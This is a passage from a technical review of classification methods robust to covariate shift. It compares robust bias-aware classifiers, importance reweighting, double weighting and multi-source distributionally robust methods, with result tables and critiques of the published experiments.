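| Abalone | 33% | 46% | 43% | 42% | 48% | 47% | 39% |
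| MNIST, 7 or 9 | 50% | 87% | 85% | 86% | 86% | 71% | 83% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 50% | 88% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 75% | 85% |

The kernel robust classifier was at most three percentage points more accurate than kernel logistic regression, so its large advantage in log-loss comes almost entirely from its lower confidence. On the Sat dataset, the linear robust classifier was right only 10% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, yet its log-loss was below the baseline.

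Segment shows the opposite problem. The kernel robust classifier's top label was right 71% of the time, but its log-loss was 2.53 bits. Giving the top label 71% and dividing the rest equally among the other six would have lost about 1.62 bits. The classifier had learned a good deal about the labels that its probabilities did not reflect. (An analyst without target labels could not have known the 71% figure, of course.)

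The wins are also large partly because the rivals had little protection against giving the true label a probability near zero. An average loss of 205 bits means that the probabilities given to the true labels had a geometric mean of about 10^(−62). Neither paper tests averaging the classifier's probabilities with uniform ones, which would prevent such losses. This needs no target labels and limits the loss on any example to one bit more than the baseline.

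The accuracy table allows a rough estimate of the effect of equal averaging. If kernel logistic regression had been nearly certain of every prediction, averaging would have brought its loss to about 2.1 bits on Vehicle, 2.9 on Sat and 1.7 on Abalone. The kernel robust classifier would still have a lower loss on all three, but only by tenths of a bit. On Segment, logistic regression would have the lower loss, at about 1.7 bits against the robust classifier's 2.53. So the experiments show that the robust classifier avoids disastrous overconfidence, but they are weak evidence that it uses the data better than a competing method with a simple safeguard.

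The MNIST results are the best in absolute terms but the hardest to reconcile with the theory. If the noise was independent in each pixel, noisy images almost never have the blank margins of clean ones, so the true density ratio is close to zero for nearly every target image. Exact ratios would have given predictions close to 50% and a loss of about 1 bit. The actual losses of 0.42 and 0.39 bits suggest that the estimated ratios were much less extreme than the true ones, and that this error reduced the loss.

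### An outside test

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Target Contrastive Pessimistic Discriminant Analysis*, compared the robust bias-aware classifier with their own method and several others. Their method departs from the ordinary source classifier only when doing so cannot increase the loss on the given target inputs, whatever their labels. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random ranking gives 50%.

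In the first task, the classifiers predicted rain at one Australian weather station from data gathered at another, and the robust bias-aware classifier was among the best. In the second, they trained on data from one hospital and predicted heart disease at another, with hospitals in Hungary, Switzerland, California and Ohio. The robust classifier did much worse here, often scoring below 50%, and its results dropped most where the hospitals differed most in disease rates and the amount of missing data.

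Kouw and Loog suggest that the classifier does poorly because it relies on statistics being similar in both populations. But it matches source averages only on source inputs, so a change in P(y|x) between hospitals seems a likelier cause, and missing values could easily produce one. Their measure also depends on how patients are ranked, which the method's guarantee on average log-loss does not protect. The density ratio can change the ranking of two patients by pulling one prediction closer to 50% than the other.

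They conclude that the method loses predictive power where the source has limited support, and that it is unsuitable when the source and target populations differ greatly. This fairly describes its ranking and accuracy, but under log-loss a near-uniform prediction may still be the right one where source support is limited.

### An adversary that mixes several sources

Averages of statistics are only one way to limit the adversary. An analyst with labelled data from several hospitals can instead require the adversary to stay within what those hospitals have observed. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study this version (cross-entropy is another name for log-loss). Each of L sources has its own conditional label distribution P_l(y|x), and the adversary chooses a mixture:

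A(y|x) = Σ_l γ_l · P_l(y|x), with weights γ_l ≥ 0 that sum to 1

The inputs still come from the target, but P(y|x) no longer has to be the same everywhere. The worst case covers the true target distribution if that distribution is a mixture of the sources.

Suppose that two hospitals record a disease in 90% and 30% of comparable patients. The adversary can choose any weighted average of the two rates, so the predictor's best choice is 50%. If the hospitals record 90% and 85%, the predictor's best choice is 85%. The weights must be the same for all patients, which further restricts the adversary. If one hospital has rates of 90% for men and 30% for women, the other has the reverse, and half of the target patients are men, the adversary cannot reach 50% for both sexes. Its best choice is to weight the hospitals equally, which gives 60% for both.

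This adversary represents disagreement between sources, whereas Liu and Ziebart's represents what one source leaves undetermined. If all the hospitals agree, the mixture classifier can be confident even about types of patient that they rarely see, but if they all estimated P(y|x) badly for those patients, the mixtures do not include the true P(y|x).

There is nonetheless a close mathematical connection. Guo and colleagues restrict the predictor to logistic regression. With two labels, the game in natural units is

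min over θ of max over γ of { E_trg[ln(1 + exp(θ·x))] − θ · Σ_l γ_l · μ_l }, where μ_l = E_trg[P_l(1|x) · x]

(The paper defines μ_l with the opposite sign.) For fixed weights γ, minimizing over θ is equivalent to finding the label distribution with the highest target entropy, subject to the target average of label times input equaling the mixture of the μ_l. The adversary then picks the weights that allow the most entropy. This is again a maximum-entropy problem, but its constraints apply to target averages and permit a range of values.

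Estimating those target averages reintroduces the importance weights. Guo and colleagues fit a model of P_l(y|x) to each source and average its predictions over the target inputs. They then correct the result with the model's errors on source examples, multiplied by the importance weights. The remaining bias depends on the product of the model's error and the weights' error, so it can be small even when neither is very accurate. The correction requires each source to cover the target's inputs.

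Guo and colleagues prove that the error in the coefficients θ shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the number of inputs and n is the size of the smallest source sample. This requires many more unlabelled target inputs than labelled source examples, and sources that differ enough from one another. If two sources are nearly identical, the data can't determine which should get the weight. In 500 simulations with two such sources, the estimated weight of the first varied widely between 0 and 1. The coefficients then did not follow a normal distribution, and standard confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. To correct this, Guo and colleagues randomly perturb the estimated averages several hundred times and take the union of the resulting intervals.

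In a simulation, the proposed classifier had a lower worst-case loss than both a classifier trained on the pooled sources and Group DRO. Group DRO is an earlier method that uses no target data, and its adversary mixes the full source distributions, including the inputs. The proposed method minimizes the same worst-case loss used in the comparison, so the result mainly shows that the estimation works.

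Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, apply a similar adversary to images. They also let the adversary shift each target input slightly, to protect against having only a few target images. If there is only one source, they create ten artificial ones by drawing random subsamples, each a fifth of the original size. They justify this by assuming that the source mixes different subpopulations and that some subsamples will resemble one of them. If the source is homogeneous, however, the subsamples would differ only by sampling noise, and the adversary would represent little more than that noise.

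Kim and colleagues report accuracy, not log-loss. For a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers and used on handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 59.6% without adaptation to 92.0% with 100 unlabelled target images per digit, and to 87.0% with ten. Combining the method with STAR, an existing adaptation technique, raised accuracy to 94.4% with 100 images and 91.3% with ten. For all these results, they chose the settings using ten labelled target images per digit. When they chose the settings without target labels, the combined version reached 92.9% and 85.1%.

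Gains varied widely on datasets with misleading backgrounds or other attributes. On Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour is misleading, target accuracy rose only from 0.9% to 7.5%. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, it rose from 48.4% to 87.3% with target labels for tuning and to 83.3% without them. The Waterbirds target contained only waterbirds on land, so a classifier that always answered "waterbird" would have scored 100%. Part of the gain could therefore come from predicting "waterbird" more often overall.

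## Between full caution and full reweighting

Liu and Ziebart proved in 2014 that the robust classifier and reweighted logistic regression solve the same game with different constraints on the adversary. Methods between these two are possible, and they differ in how far beyond the source distribution the analyst expects the measured statistics to hold.

### Reweighting as the same game

In the robust game, the adversary must reproduce the source averages of the statistics. Suppose the analyst instead estimates their target averages by reweighting the source examples, and makes the adversary reproduce those:

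Σ_x P_trg(x) · Σ_y A(y|x) · f(x,y) = c′, where c′ is the average of w(x) · f(x,y) over the source examples

The derivation of the classifier then changes in one place. The target density now multiplies the statistics as well as the entropy, so setting the derivative to zero gives

−P_trg(x) · ln A(y|x) − P_trg(x) + P_trg(x) · θ·f(x,y) + λ(x) = 0

Dividing by P_trg(x) leaves θ·f(x,y) with no density ratio in front, which is the formula for ordinary logistic regression. The training gradient is c′ minus the target average of the statistics under the classifier's own probabilities. If the analyst estimates that average by reweighting too, the gradient is

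(1/m) · Σ_i w(x_i) · [f(x_i,y_i) − Σ_y P_θ(y|x_i) · f(x_i,y)]

This is the gradient of the reweighted log-likelihood over m source examples, so the solution is reweighted logistic regression.

Liu and Ziebart describe the extra assumption as particularly strong, and suggest it for cases where an expert knows that the reweighted statistics represent the target. Its strength depends on the sample size. If the source covers the target, the reweighting identity guarantees that c′ converges to the true target average, so with unlimited data covariate shift alone justifies the constraint. Reweighted logistic regression then has the same equality between expected loss and target entropy as the robust classifier. With a small sample, requiring an exact match means relying on a very noisy estimate.

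The two-cell example shows how noisy reweighted estimates can be. Cell A holds 80% of the source and 20% of the target, cell B holds the rest, and the true positive rates are 0.9 and 0.6. With 50 source examples, the reweighted share of positives has a standard error of 0.17, which gives a 95% interval of 0.66 ± 0.34. An adversary with that much slack can set the positive rate to 50% in both cells, so the game guarantees nothing better than the uniform baseline of 1 bit. The unweighted share of 0.84 has a margin of only 0.10, and the robust game with that slack still guarantees a log-loss of at most about 0.95 bits. Reweighting is overconfident in small samples because analysts usually leave out the slack. If they included it, reweighting could be more cautious than the robust game.

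### A distribution between source and target

In 2017 Liu and Ziebart introduced a generalization distribution, P_gen, over the inputs. The analyst assumes that the statistics carry over from the source to P_gen. The adversary must reproduce their averages under P_gen, which the analyst estimates by giving each source example the weight P_gen(x)/P_src(x). The classifier becomes

P_θ(y|x) = exp([P_gen(x)/P_trg(x)] · θ·f(x,y)) / Z(x)

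Setting P_gen = P_src gives the robust classifier, and setting P_gen = P_trg gives reweighting. Any other choice splits the importance weight into two factors:

w(x) = [P_gen(x)/P_src(x)] · [P_trg(x)/P_gen(x)]

The first factor determines how much a source example counts in training, and the second determines how much the classifier scales down its score at that input. Choosing P_gen close to the target makes training noisier, while choosing it close to the source makes predictions less confident where source data are sparse.

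The table compares three choices for the two cells. The losses are in bits and assume exact averages. The standard error is for 50 examples under the first pair of rates.

| Share of P_gen in cell A | Standard error of the average | Loss if rates are 0.9 and 0.6 | Loss if 1 and 0.2 | Loss if 0.8 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (robust) | 0.05 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.872 | 0.981 | 0.579 |
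| 20% (reweighting) | 0.17 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.242 |

The middle choice does best under the first pair of rates and comes within 0.002 bits of the best possible loss. Under the second pair, it does worse than either extreme. An intermediate constraint therefore doesn't always give an intermediate loss, and the analyst can't tell from the inputs alone which pair of rates applies.

Liu and Ziebart illustrated the choice with 100 points in two dimensions, 5% label noise and a source that lies entirely inside the target. As they widened P_gen from the source towards the target, the region of confident predictions grew. The target log-loss improved at both intermediate settings but worsened when P_gen equalled the target, because the classifier extended noisy labels over the whole space.

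### Separate ratios for groups of inputs

The density ratio of a whole input can be tiny even if no single variable has shifted much. For example, if an input has 20 independent variables, each with a ratio of 0.8, the joint ratio is 0.8^20, or about 0.012. A score difference of 2 then gives a probability of 50.6%, compared with 83% at a ratio of 0.8.

Liu and Ziebart therefore divide the input variables into groups, which they call views. Each statistic uses the variables of one view, x_v. For a view that the analyst expects to carry over, they set

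P_gen(x) = P_src(x_v) · P_trg(x_rest | x_v)

Here x_rest stands for all the other variables. The view keeps its source distribution, while the other variables follow the target. Dividing by P_trg(x) leaves only the view's own ratio, P_src(x_v)/P_trg(x_v), in front of its statistics. Statistics from the remaining views keep the joint ratio r(x). The score of a label is then

Σ_v [P_src(x_v)/P_trg(x_v)] · θ_v·f_v(x_v,y) + r(x) · Σ_u θ_u·f_u(x_u,y)

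where v runs over the views that carry over and u over the others. If a hospital's patients differ from the source in age but not in blood pressure, the classifier can use blood pressure with nearly full confidence, even for a patient whose age is rare in the source.

Large weights return in training, however, because the analyst must weight each source example by P_trg(x_rest | x_v)/P_src(x_rest | x_v) to measure the averages for a view. In the example with 20 variables, that weight is 1.25^19, or about 69. The analyst estimates the weight with two domain classifiers, one trained on all the variables and one on the view alone.

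In the first set of experiments, every input variable was its own view. A variable carried over if its estimated source and target distributions differed by less than 0.1 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over both directions. Liu and Ziebart drew 30 pairs of biased samples from each of four datasets, with 100 source and 100 target examples in each pair. The table gives the average target log-loss:

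| Dataset | Uniform baseline (bits) | Robust with views | Robust | Logistic regression | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (3 labels) | 1.58 | 1.039 | 1.105 | 1.385 | 1.299 |
| Vertebral (3) | 1.58 | 0.577 | 0.830 | 0.811 | 0.810 |
| Vehicle (4) | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2.82 | 2.59 |
| Spam (2) | 1.00 | 0.853 | 1.804 | 1.981 | 0.969 |

Liu and Ziebart do not state the base of the logarithm, but their figures must be in bits. On a later task with six labels, the robust results are around 2.4 to 2.5, which they call "close to random" and usually better than the baseline. The baseline for six labels is 2.585 in bits but only 1.79 with natural logarithms.

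The version with views had the lowest average loss on all four datasets, although Liu and Ziebart consider its result on Seed comparable to the plain robust classifier's. On Vertebral, the plain robust classifier did slightly worse than logistic regression with no correction.

### Worse than uniform on Spam

The plain robust classifier had an average log-loss of 1.804 bits on Spam over 30 experiments. With two labels, its expected loss is guaranteed to be at most 1 bit if the true distribution lies in the adversary's set and the density ratios are correct.

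The estimated density ratios were probably wrong. Liu and Ziebart divided each dataset into source and target parts by the value of one variable, then sampled within each part. If the division was clean, source and target have no inputs in common, and the true ratio is zero at every target input. The exact ratio would then have given uniform predictions and a loss of exactly 1 bit. Their domain classifier was a logistic regression with a substantial penalty, which pulls the ratios towards 1 and the robust classifier towards logistic regression. The robust loss was indeed close to that of logistic regression, at 1.981 bits.

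However, reweighting used ratios estimated in the same way, and with ratios close to 1 it should also have resembled logistic regression. Yet its log-loss was only 0.969 bits. The penalty on the coefficients, which Liu and Ziebart chose by weighted cross-validation, may explain this. A heavy penalty pushes the log-loss of any of these classifiers towards 1 bit, and cross-validation may have selected a heavy penalty for reweighting but not for the robust classifier.

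The slack was probably too small as well. For 57 statistics between 0 and 1 measured on 100 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.20 that holds for all 57 averages at once with 95% confidence. Four of the five penalties that Liu and Ziebart tried were 0.0625 or less. If we read the penalty as slack, only the largest value, 1, was enough to cover the sampling error. With less slack, the true distribution can easily lie outside the adversary's set.

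The published averages do not separate these causes, but they show that the 1-bit bound offers no protection in practice if the ratios and the slack are unreliable. Capping the ratio would not have solved the problem if the estimates were too close to 1.

### Text in two languages

The second set of experiments used documents in six categories, written in English and machine-translated into four other languages. Each example combined two language versions of a document, and target examples kept one of the source languages and replaced the other. Liu and Ziebart reduced each language to 100 principal components and drew 500 source and 500 target examples.

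| Source languages | Target languages | Robust with views | Robust | Logistic regression | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, French | German, French | 1.88 | 2.44 | 11.04 | 10.39 |
| English, German | French, German | 1.69 | 2.38 | 6.53 | 6.15 |
| Italian, German | French, German | 1.96 | 2.48 | 8.40 | 7.59 |
| English, Italian | German, Italian | 1.94 | 2.54 | 12.72 | 8.31 |

A uniform guess has a log-loss of 2.585 bits. The plain robust classifier's loss was 0.05 to 0.21 bits lower, and the loss of the version with views was 0.63 to 0.90 bits lower. The geometric mean probability of the true category was 17% to 19% for the plain version and 26% to 31% for the version with views, compared with 16.7% for a uniform guess.

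Logistic regression failed badly because it applied coefficients fitted to one language to the components of another. The tenth component of the English text need not mean the same as the tenth component of the German text. Near-uniform predictions were a sensible response to that change, but the plain robust classifier also gave up the information in the language that had stayed the same, because the joint ratio is small whenever any part of the input is unfamiliar.

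By design, one language in each task did not change, so the assumption behind the views was correct. Liu and Ziebart did not compare their method with an obvious competitor, logistic regression trained only on the unchanged language. The results therefore show that views remove much of the unnecessary caution, but not that they do better than discarding the variables that changed.

### Double weighting

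Views depend on a sensible division of the variables. Segovia-Martín and colleagues take a different approach, which treats the input as a whole and limits both kinds of ratio. They give each target input a weight α(x) and each source input a weight β(x), chosen so that

α(x) · P_trg(x) = β(x) · P_src(x)

Under covariate shift, the source average of β(x) · f(x,y) then equals the target average of α(x) · f(x,y) for any statistic f. The adversary has to reproduce this average, and the classifier multiplies its score at x by α(x). Reweighting corresponds to α = 1 and β = w, and the robust method to α = r and β = 1. Segovia-Martín and colleagues propose a choice with a cap, C:

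α(x) = min(C · r(x), 1) and β(x) = min(w(x), C)

In the Xbox poll, reweighting counts each woman 7.6 times. With C = 2, she counts twice, and the classifier multiplies its score for women by 0.26. Men keep their weight of 0.51 and their full score. Scaling the score avoids the bias that capping the weights alone would introduce into the averages, but it makes the classifier less confident about women.

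The product α(x) · P_trg(x) equals the smaller of P_trg(x) and C · P_src(x). Up to a constant factor, this is a generalization distribution in the sense of the 2017 paper, concentrated where source and target overlap. If C is at least as large as the largest importance weight, the method is reweighting. If C is below the smallest weight, α(x) is C times the density ratio P_src(x)/P_trg(x) and β is constant, so the method is the robust classifier once the coefficients absorb the constant. Raising the cap C from the smallest weight to the largest moves the method from the robust classifier to reweighting.

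It also removes both support conditions. For inputs found only in the target, α is zero and the prediction is uniform, while examples with inputs found only in the source do not count because β is zero. Because α never exceeds 1, a large ratio alone no longer produces an extremely confident prediction for an input that is much more typical of the source.

In practice, Segovia-Martín and colleagues choose both sets of weights without estimating densities. They extend kernel mean matching, a method that weights the source inputs so that the average of many functions of the input, defined by a kernel, matches the target average. With φ(x) for those functions, their program minimizes the squared distance between

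the average of α_j · φ(x_j) over the target inputs and the average of β_i · φ(x_i) over the source inputs

under four constraints:

- Each β_i lies between 0 and B/√D, where B is the largest importance weight and D ≥ 1 is a setting.
- Each α_j lies between 0 and 1.
- The averages of the α_j and the β_i agree up to a small tolerance.
- The root-mean-square distance of the α_j from 1 is at most 1 − 1/√D.

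The last constraint is necessary because, without it, setting every weight to zero would match the averages perfectly. If D = 1, the constraint forces every α_j to equal 1, and the program reduces to ordinary kernel mean matching. If D = 4, the constraint allows a typical distance of 0.5. The problem is quadratic and convex, with one unknown for each source example and one for each target input.

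### The gain in effective sample size

Lowering the cap reduces the sampling error. For C = B/√D and no slack, Segovia-Martín and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ V_∞ + M · ‖θ_∞ − θ‖ · √(2 · B² · ln(2/δ) / (D · m))

Here m is the number of source examples and M limits the size of the statistics. V_∞ and θ_∞ are the worst-case loss and the coefficients that exact averages would give. The corresponding error for reweighting has B²/m in place of B²/(D·m), so they describe the gain as a D-fold increase in effective sample size. With D = 4, a thousand examples give the error term of four thousand. (They measure the difference in coefficients by its largest entry. With several statistics, the proof needs the sum of the entries and a slightly larger logarithm.)

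The gain applies to the averages, and the loss improves by less. In the two-cell example, B = 4, so D = 4 means a cap of 2. With the first pair of rates and 50 examples, the standard error of the average falls from 0.17 to 0.08. But the classifier multiplies its score in cell B by 0.5, so the required coefficient is 1.30, compared with 0.66 under reweighting. By the usual large-sample approximation, the extra loss from sampling error falls by about a third, whereas four times the data would reduce it by three quarters. V_∞ also depends on D. It falls from 0.925 to 0.892 bits in this example, but would rise with positive rates of 0.8 and 1.

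The matching program has a related weakness. With unlimited data, one of its perfect solutions sets every α to 1/√D and every β to w(x)/√D. This satisfies all four constraints, but it is still reweighting on a different scale, because the coefficients can grow by a factor of √D to cancel the change. The program therefore does not always find the capped weights, and a smaller matching error does not prove that the classifier is more stable.

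To choose D, Segovia-Martín and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 100 and took the one with the lowest computed worst-case loss. This method can select a low D when there are many examples, because the slack needed to allow for sampling error is then small anyway.

### Twenty-one comparisons

Segovia-Martín and colleagues first ran a simulation in which source and target were different mixtures of the same two bell curves. At one extreme, the importance weight reached about 11 and the density ratio stayed near 2; at the other, these values were reversed. They used exact densities and 1,000 repetitions with samples of 100. Reweighting did poorly when the source barely covered part of the target, and the robust method did poorly in the reverse case, but double weighting worked acceptably in both cases.

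They then compared error rates on real data. For the first four datasets in the table, they sampled source and target with opposite biases, based on the median of one input variable or of the first principal component (PCA). The last five rows are pairs of topics from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online messages, with source and target taken from different periods. "Flattened" reweighting uses the square roots of the weights. "Relative" reweighting compares the target with an equal mixture of source and target, so no weight can exceed 2. The last two columns give the log-loss version of double weighting, with D chosen as described above and with D = 1. All figures are percentage error rates averaged over 100 random splits.

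| Scenario | Reweighted | Flattened | Relative | Robust | Kernel mean matching | Double weighting | Same, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, variable 1 | 55 | 48 | 29 | 34 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| Blood, variable 2 | 39 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 41 |
| Blood, variable 3 | 43 | 41 | 36 | 39 | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Blood, PCA | 48 | 48 | 29 | 44 | 30 | 28 | 32 |
| Breast cancer, variable 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
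| Breast cancer, variable 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Breast cancer, variable 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Breast cancer, PCA | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Haberman, variable 1 | 48 | 47 | 31 | 41 | 34 | 29 | 38 |
| Haberman, variable 2 | 46 | 44 | 31 | 39 | 36 | 30 | 39 |
| Haberman, variable 3 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 36 | 42 | 36 | 46 |
| Haberman, PCA | 43 | 42 | 29 | 42 | 35 | 31 | 39 |
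| Ringnorm, variable 1 | 27 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Ringnorm, variable 2 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 27 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Ringnorm, variable 3 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 27 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| Ringnorm, PCA | 32 | 29 | 25 | 26 | 28 | 26 | 30 |
| Computing or science | 41 | 41 | 41 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 25 |
| Computing or talk | 37 | 37 | 37 | 40 | 34 | 11 | 17 |
| Recreation or science | 43 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 41 | 17 | 19 |
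| Recreation or talk | 40 | 40 | 40 | 41 | 38 | 15 | 18 |
| Science or talk | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 39 | 20 | 22 |

The plain robust method was never the best or tied for the best. It had a lower error rate than plain reweighting in 11 scenarios and a higher one in 8. Double weighting matched or beat every other method in 17 scenarios.

The method's largest advantage was on 20 Newsgroups, but most of it did not come from double weighting. With D = 1, every α equals 1, so there is no double weighting, yet the error rates were already 15 to 22 percentage points below those of kernel mean matching. Allowing a larger D reduced them by only two to six more points. The training method is a more likely explanation for the initial gap, because it gives each statistic its own slack, and these tasks had 1,000 word statistics and only 1,000 source examples.

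On Haberman, the second set of weights helped much more, reducing the error rate by eight to ten percentage points compared with D = 1. Some of the gain may come from choosing the more common label more often. About three quarters of the examples in Haberman and Blood have the same label, so a classifier that always chose it would be wrong on about 24% of each full dataset, which is lower than any error rate in the table for those two. This comparison is not exact, because the biased sampling may have changed the label proportions in the target.

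Relative reweighting, a much simpler method, was within three points of double weighting in all 16 scenarios outside 20 Newsgroups. Both methods limit the weights, but only double weighting also reduces confidence to match, so on these data the limit seems to matter more than the reduction. Error rates are a poor test of that reduction, because α does not affect the predicted label once the coefficients are fixed. Segovia-Martín and colleagues did not report log-loss, the measure that lower confidence should improve most.

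*A Unified View of Double-Weighting for Marginal Distribution Shift* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2025) later extended the approach to label shift and to several sources. Each source has its own weights, which can vary from input to input, so one hospital's data can count more for young patients and another's for old ones.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* offers a middle course that never reduces confidence, combining regression estimates fitted with different powers of the importance weights. When the model is correct, the combination concentrates near the unweighted estimate. When the model is wrong, the combination's error approaches that of the best combination as the sample grows. This helps the analyst choose between unweighted and reweighted training.

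### Who supplies the assumption

In 2014 Liu and Ziebart left the choice of generalization distribution to an expert. In their 2017 experiments they made the choice with a threshold on the input distributions, and Segovia-Martín and colleagues use the computed worst-case loss. The two automatic rules need no target labels, but without them they can't detect a change in how labels depend on inputs. For example, the word "viral" may be equally common in old and new messages but have shifted from medicine to marketing. It would pass the threshold, and the classifier would then rely on it more.

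The analyst can test part of the assumption. Given covariate shift and a source that covers the target, the source sample shows how precise the reweighted averages are. Unlabelled target inputs also show where the two populations overlap. But the analyst cannot verify covariate shift itself from these data. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, construct two targets with identical inputs, both compatible with the same labelled source, whose labels differ in one region. With more unlabelled inputs, the analyst can describe that region better but still cannot tell which target is the real one. Their result concerns classifiers that return sets of plausible labels, and it applies when nothing links the labels in source and target. Covariate shift is such a link, as they point out, but the analyst has to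 assume it.

A test on the inputs can still be useful if the analyst makes a further assumption. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies learners that may refuse to produce a classifier. One of its methods compares the averages of products of up to k input variables in the source and target. It refuses if any of them differ too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the source labels. If it accepts, then with high probability the target error rate is at most a constant multiple of λ plus a small tolerance, where λ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier in a chosen family achieves.

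The test needs no target labels, but λ depends on them. If the labels have changed so much that no classifier in the family fits both populations, λ is large and the guarantee is weak, even if the inputs pass the test. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid the dependence on λ. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and regression, and its guarantee also depends on λ.

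A few target labels can test the assumption in a way that unlabelled inputs can't, especially if the analyst collects them where the classifier relies on it most. In the two-cell example, 20 labelled target examples from cell B would be enough to estimate its positive rate to within about 0.2. That would distinguish a rate of 0.6 from 0.2, but not from 0.5.

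## Other losses, regression and fairness constraints

With log-loss, the predictor's best reply is to match the adversary's label probabilities, which turns the game into a maximum-entropy problem. Many users care more about how often the top guess is right, so in 2017 Liu and Ziebart replaced log-loss with the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

### A predictor that stops copying

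Under 0-1 loss, the predictor still chooses label probabilities, but it uses them to draw a label at random, and its expected loss at an input is the chance that this label is wrong. Copying the adversary's probabilities is then a poor reply. If the adversary gives one of two labels a probability of 82%, a predictor that copies it is wrong about 30% of the time, while one that always picks the more likely label is wrong 18% of the time. But the predictor moves first, and the adversary can exploit a fixed choice wherever the constraints allow, so the predictor has to randomize there.

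After the multipliers θ have absorbed the source constraints, a separate small game remains at each input, with payoff

Σ_y A(y|x) · [1 − Q(y|x) + r(x) · θ·f(x,y)]

A linear program can solve it. Liu and Ziebart also mention a faster closed formula that Fathony and co-authors had derived in 2016 for data without shift. Segovia-Martín and colleagues write the solution as

Q(y|x) = max(0, r(x) · θ·f(x,y) − t(x)), where t(x) = max over sets C of labels of [Σ_{y in C} r(x) · θ·f(x,y) − 1] / |C|

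The threshold t(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If three labels have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 and the density ratio is 1, the threshold is 0.15 and the probabilities are 75%, 25% and exactly zero. The log-loss formula would give 54%, 33% and 13% for the same scores. At a ratio of 0.25, the 0-1 rule gives 49%, 37% and 14%. As the ratio goes to zero, the probabilities under both rules become uniform.

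In the poll with one statistic, the two players can give different probabilities of a Democratic vote, as the table shows. The middle row uses a loss between the other two, and the discussion of generalized cross-entropy below explains that loss.

| Loss | Predictor, men | Predictor, women | Adversary, men | Adversary, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 82.1% | 52.5% | 82.1% | 52.5% |
| Intermediate (β = 2) | 95.5% | 53.6% | 82.1% | 51.8% |
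| 0-1 loss | 100% | 53.3% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

The choice of loss makes a large difference for men, who are common in the source, and almost none for women, so the caution about women comes from the constraints and the density ratio rather than from log-loss. Liu and Ziebart's two-dimensional illustrations show the same pattern. The 0-1 and log-loss classifiers are both uncertain where source examples are missing. Where source and target overlap, the 0-1 classifier is more certain, while the log-loss classifier's confidence changes gradually from the best-supported region to the least.

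Log-loss makes the outputs usable as probabilities. The 0-1 predictor's 100% for men means always guessing "Democrat", and as a forecast it would incur infinite log-loss if even one man voted Republican. Its predictions also average 96.7% on the source instead of 80%, so it lies well outside the adversary's set. Training with 0-1 loss must therefore match the source averages using the adversary's probabilities instead of the predictor's.

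In return, the 0-1 predictor guarantees a lower error rate. In the poll, its expected error rate is 34.8% against every member of Ξ. The rate could reach 40.5% if labels are drawn from the log-loss classifier's probabilities, and 59.6% if the guess is always "Democrat". But most users want a definite label and would take the most probable one, which is "Democrat" for everyone under both classifiers, so they would have only the 59.6% guarantee.

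### Accuracy on four datasets

Liu and Ziebart tested the 0-1 classifier on the four datasets that they also used for views, with the same 30 pairs of biased samples for each. They compared it with the same game played on the source distribution and with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin, with and without reweighting. The figures are average accuracies on the target:

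| Dataset | Robust 0-1 | 0-1 game without shift | SVM | Reweighted SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 83.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Vertebral | 82.3% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Vehicle | 54.7% | 53.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Spam | 75.7% | 71.1% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The robust classifier had the highest average accuracy on all four datasets, although its lead on Seed was not statistically significant. Accounting for the shift raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points over the same game that ignores the shift. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the two methods differ only in how they treat the inputs.

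The two SVM columns are harder to trust because they agree to three decimal places on every dataset, as if reweighting had no effect in any of the 120 experiments. Reweighting has little effect on an SVM that already separates its training examples perfectly, but it would be surprising if that had happened in every experiment. The table also omits the robust log-loss classifier, so it does not show whether training for accuracy gives better accuracy than training for log-loss.

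### From log-loss to the error rate

The family of losses that Bondugula and colleagues study, which runs from the random-draw error at β = 1 to log-loss as β grows, connects the two games. The loss on the true label y is

β · (1 − Q(y|x)^(1/β))

Machine-learning researchers call the family generalized cross-entropy. For any finite β, the loss never exceeds β, which limits the effect of any one mislabelled example.

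Earlier methods in this family computed probabilities with the logistic formula whatever the value of β. The training problem then had many local optima, and the models often underfitted. Bondugula and colleagues derive the formula from the game instead, so that it changes with β:

Q(y|x) = max(0, 1 + [θ·f(x,y) + ν(x)] / β)^β

Here ν(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The training problem is then convex in θ. ν(x) has no closed form at intermediate values of β, so they find it by repeated bisection and obtain gradients by implicit differentiation. With deep networks on benchmark datasets, their models were better calibrated than those of the earlier methods, particularly when some training labels were wrong.

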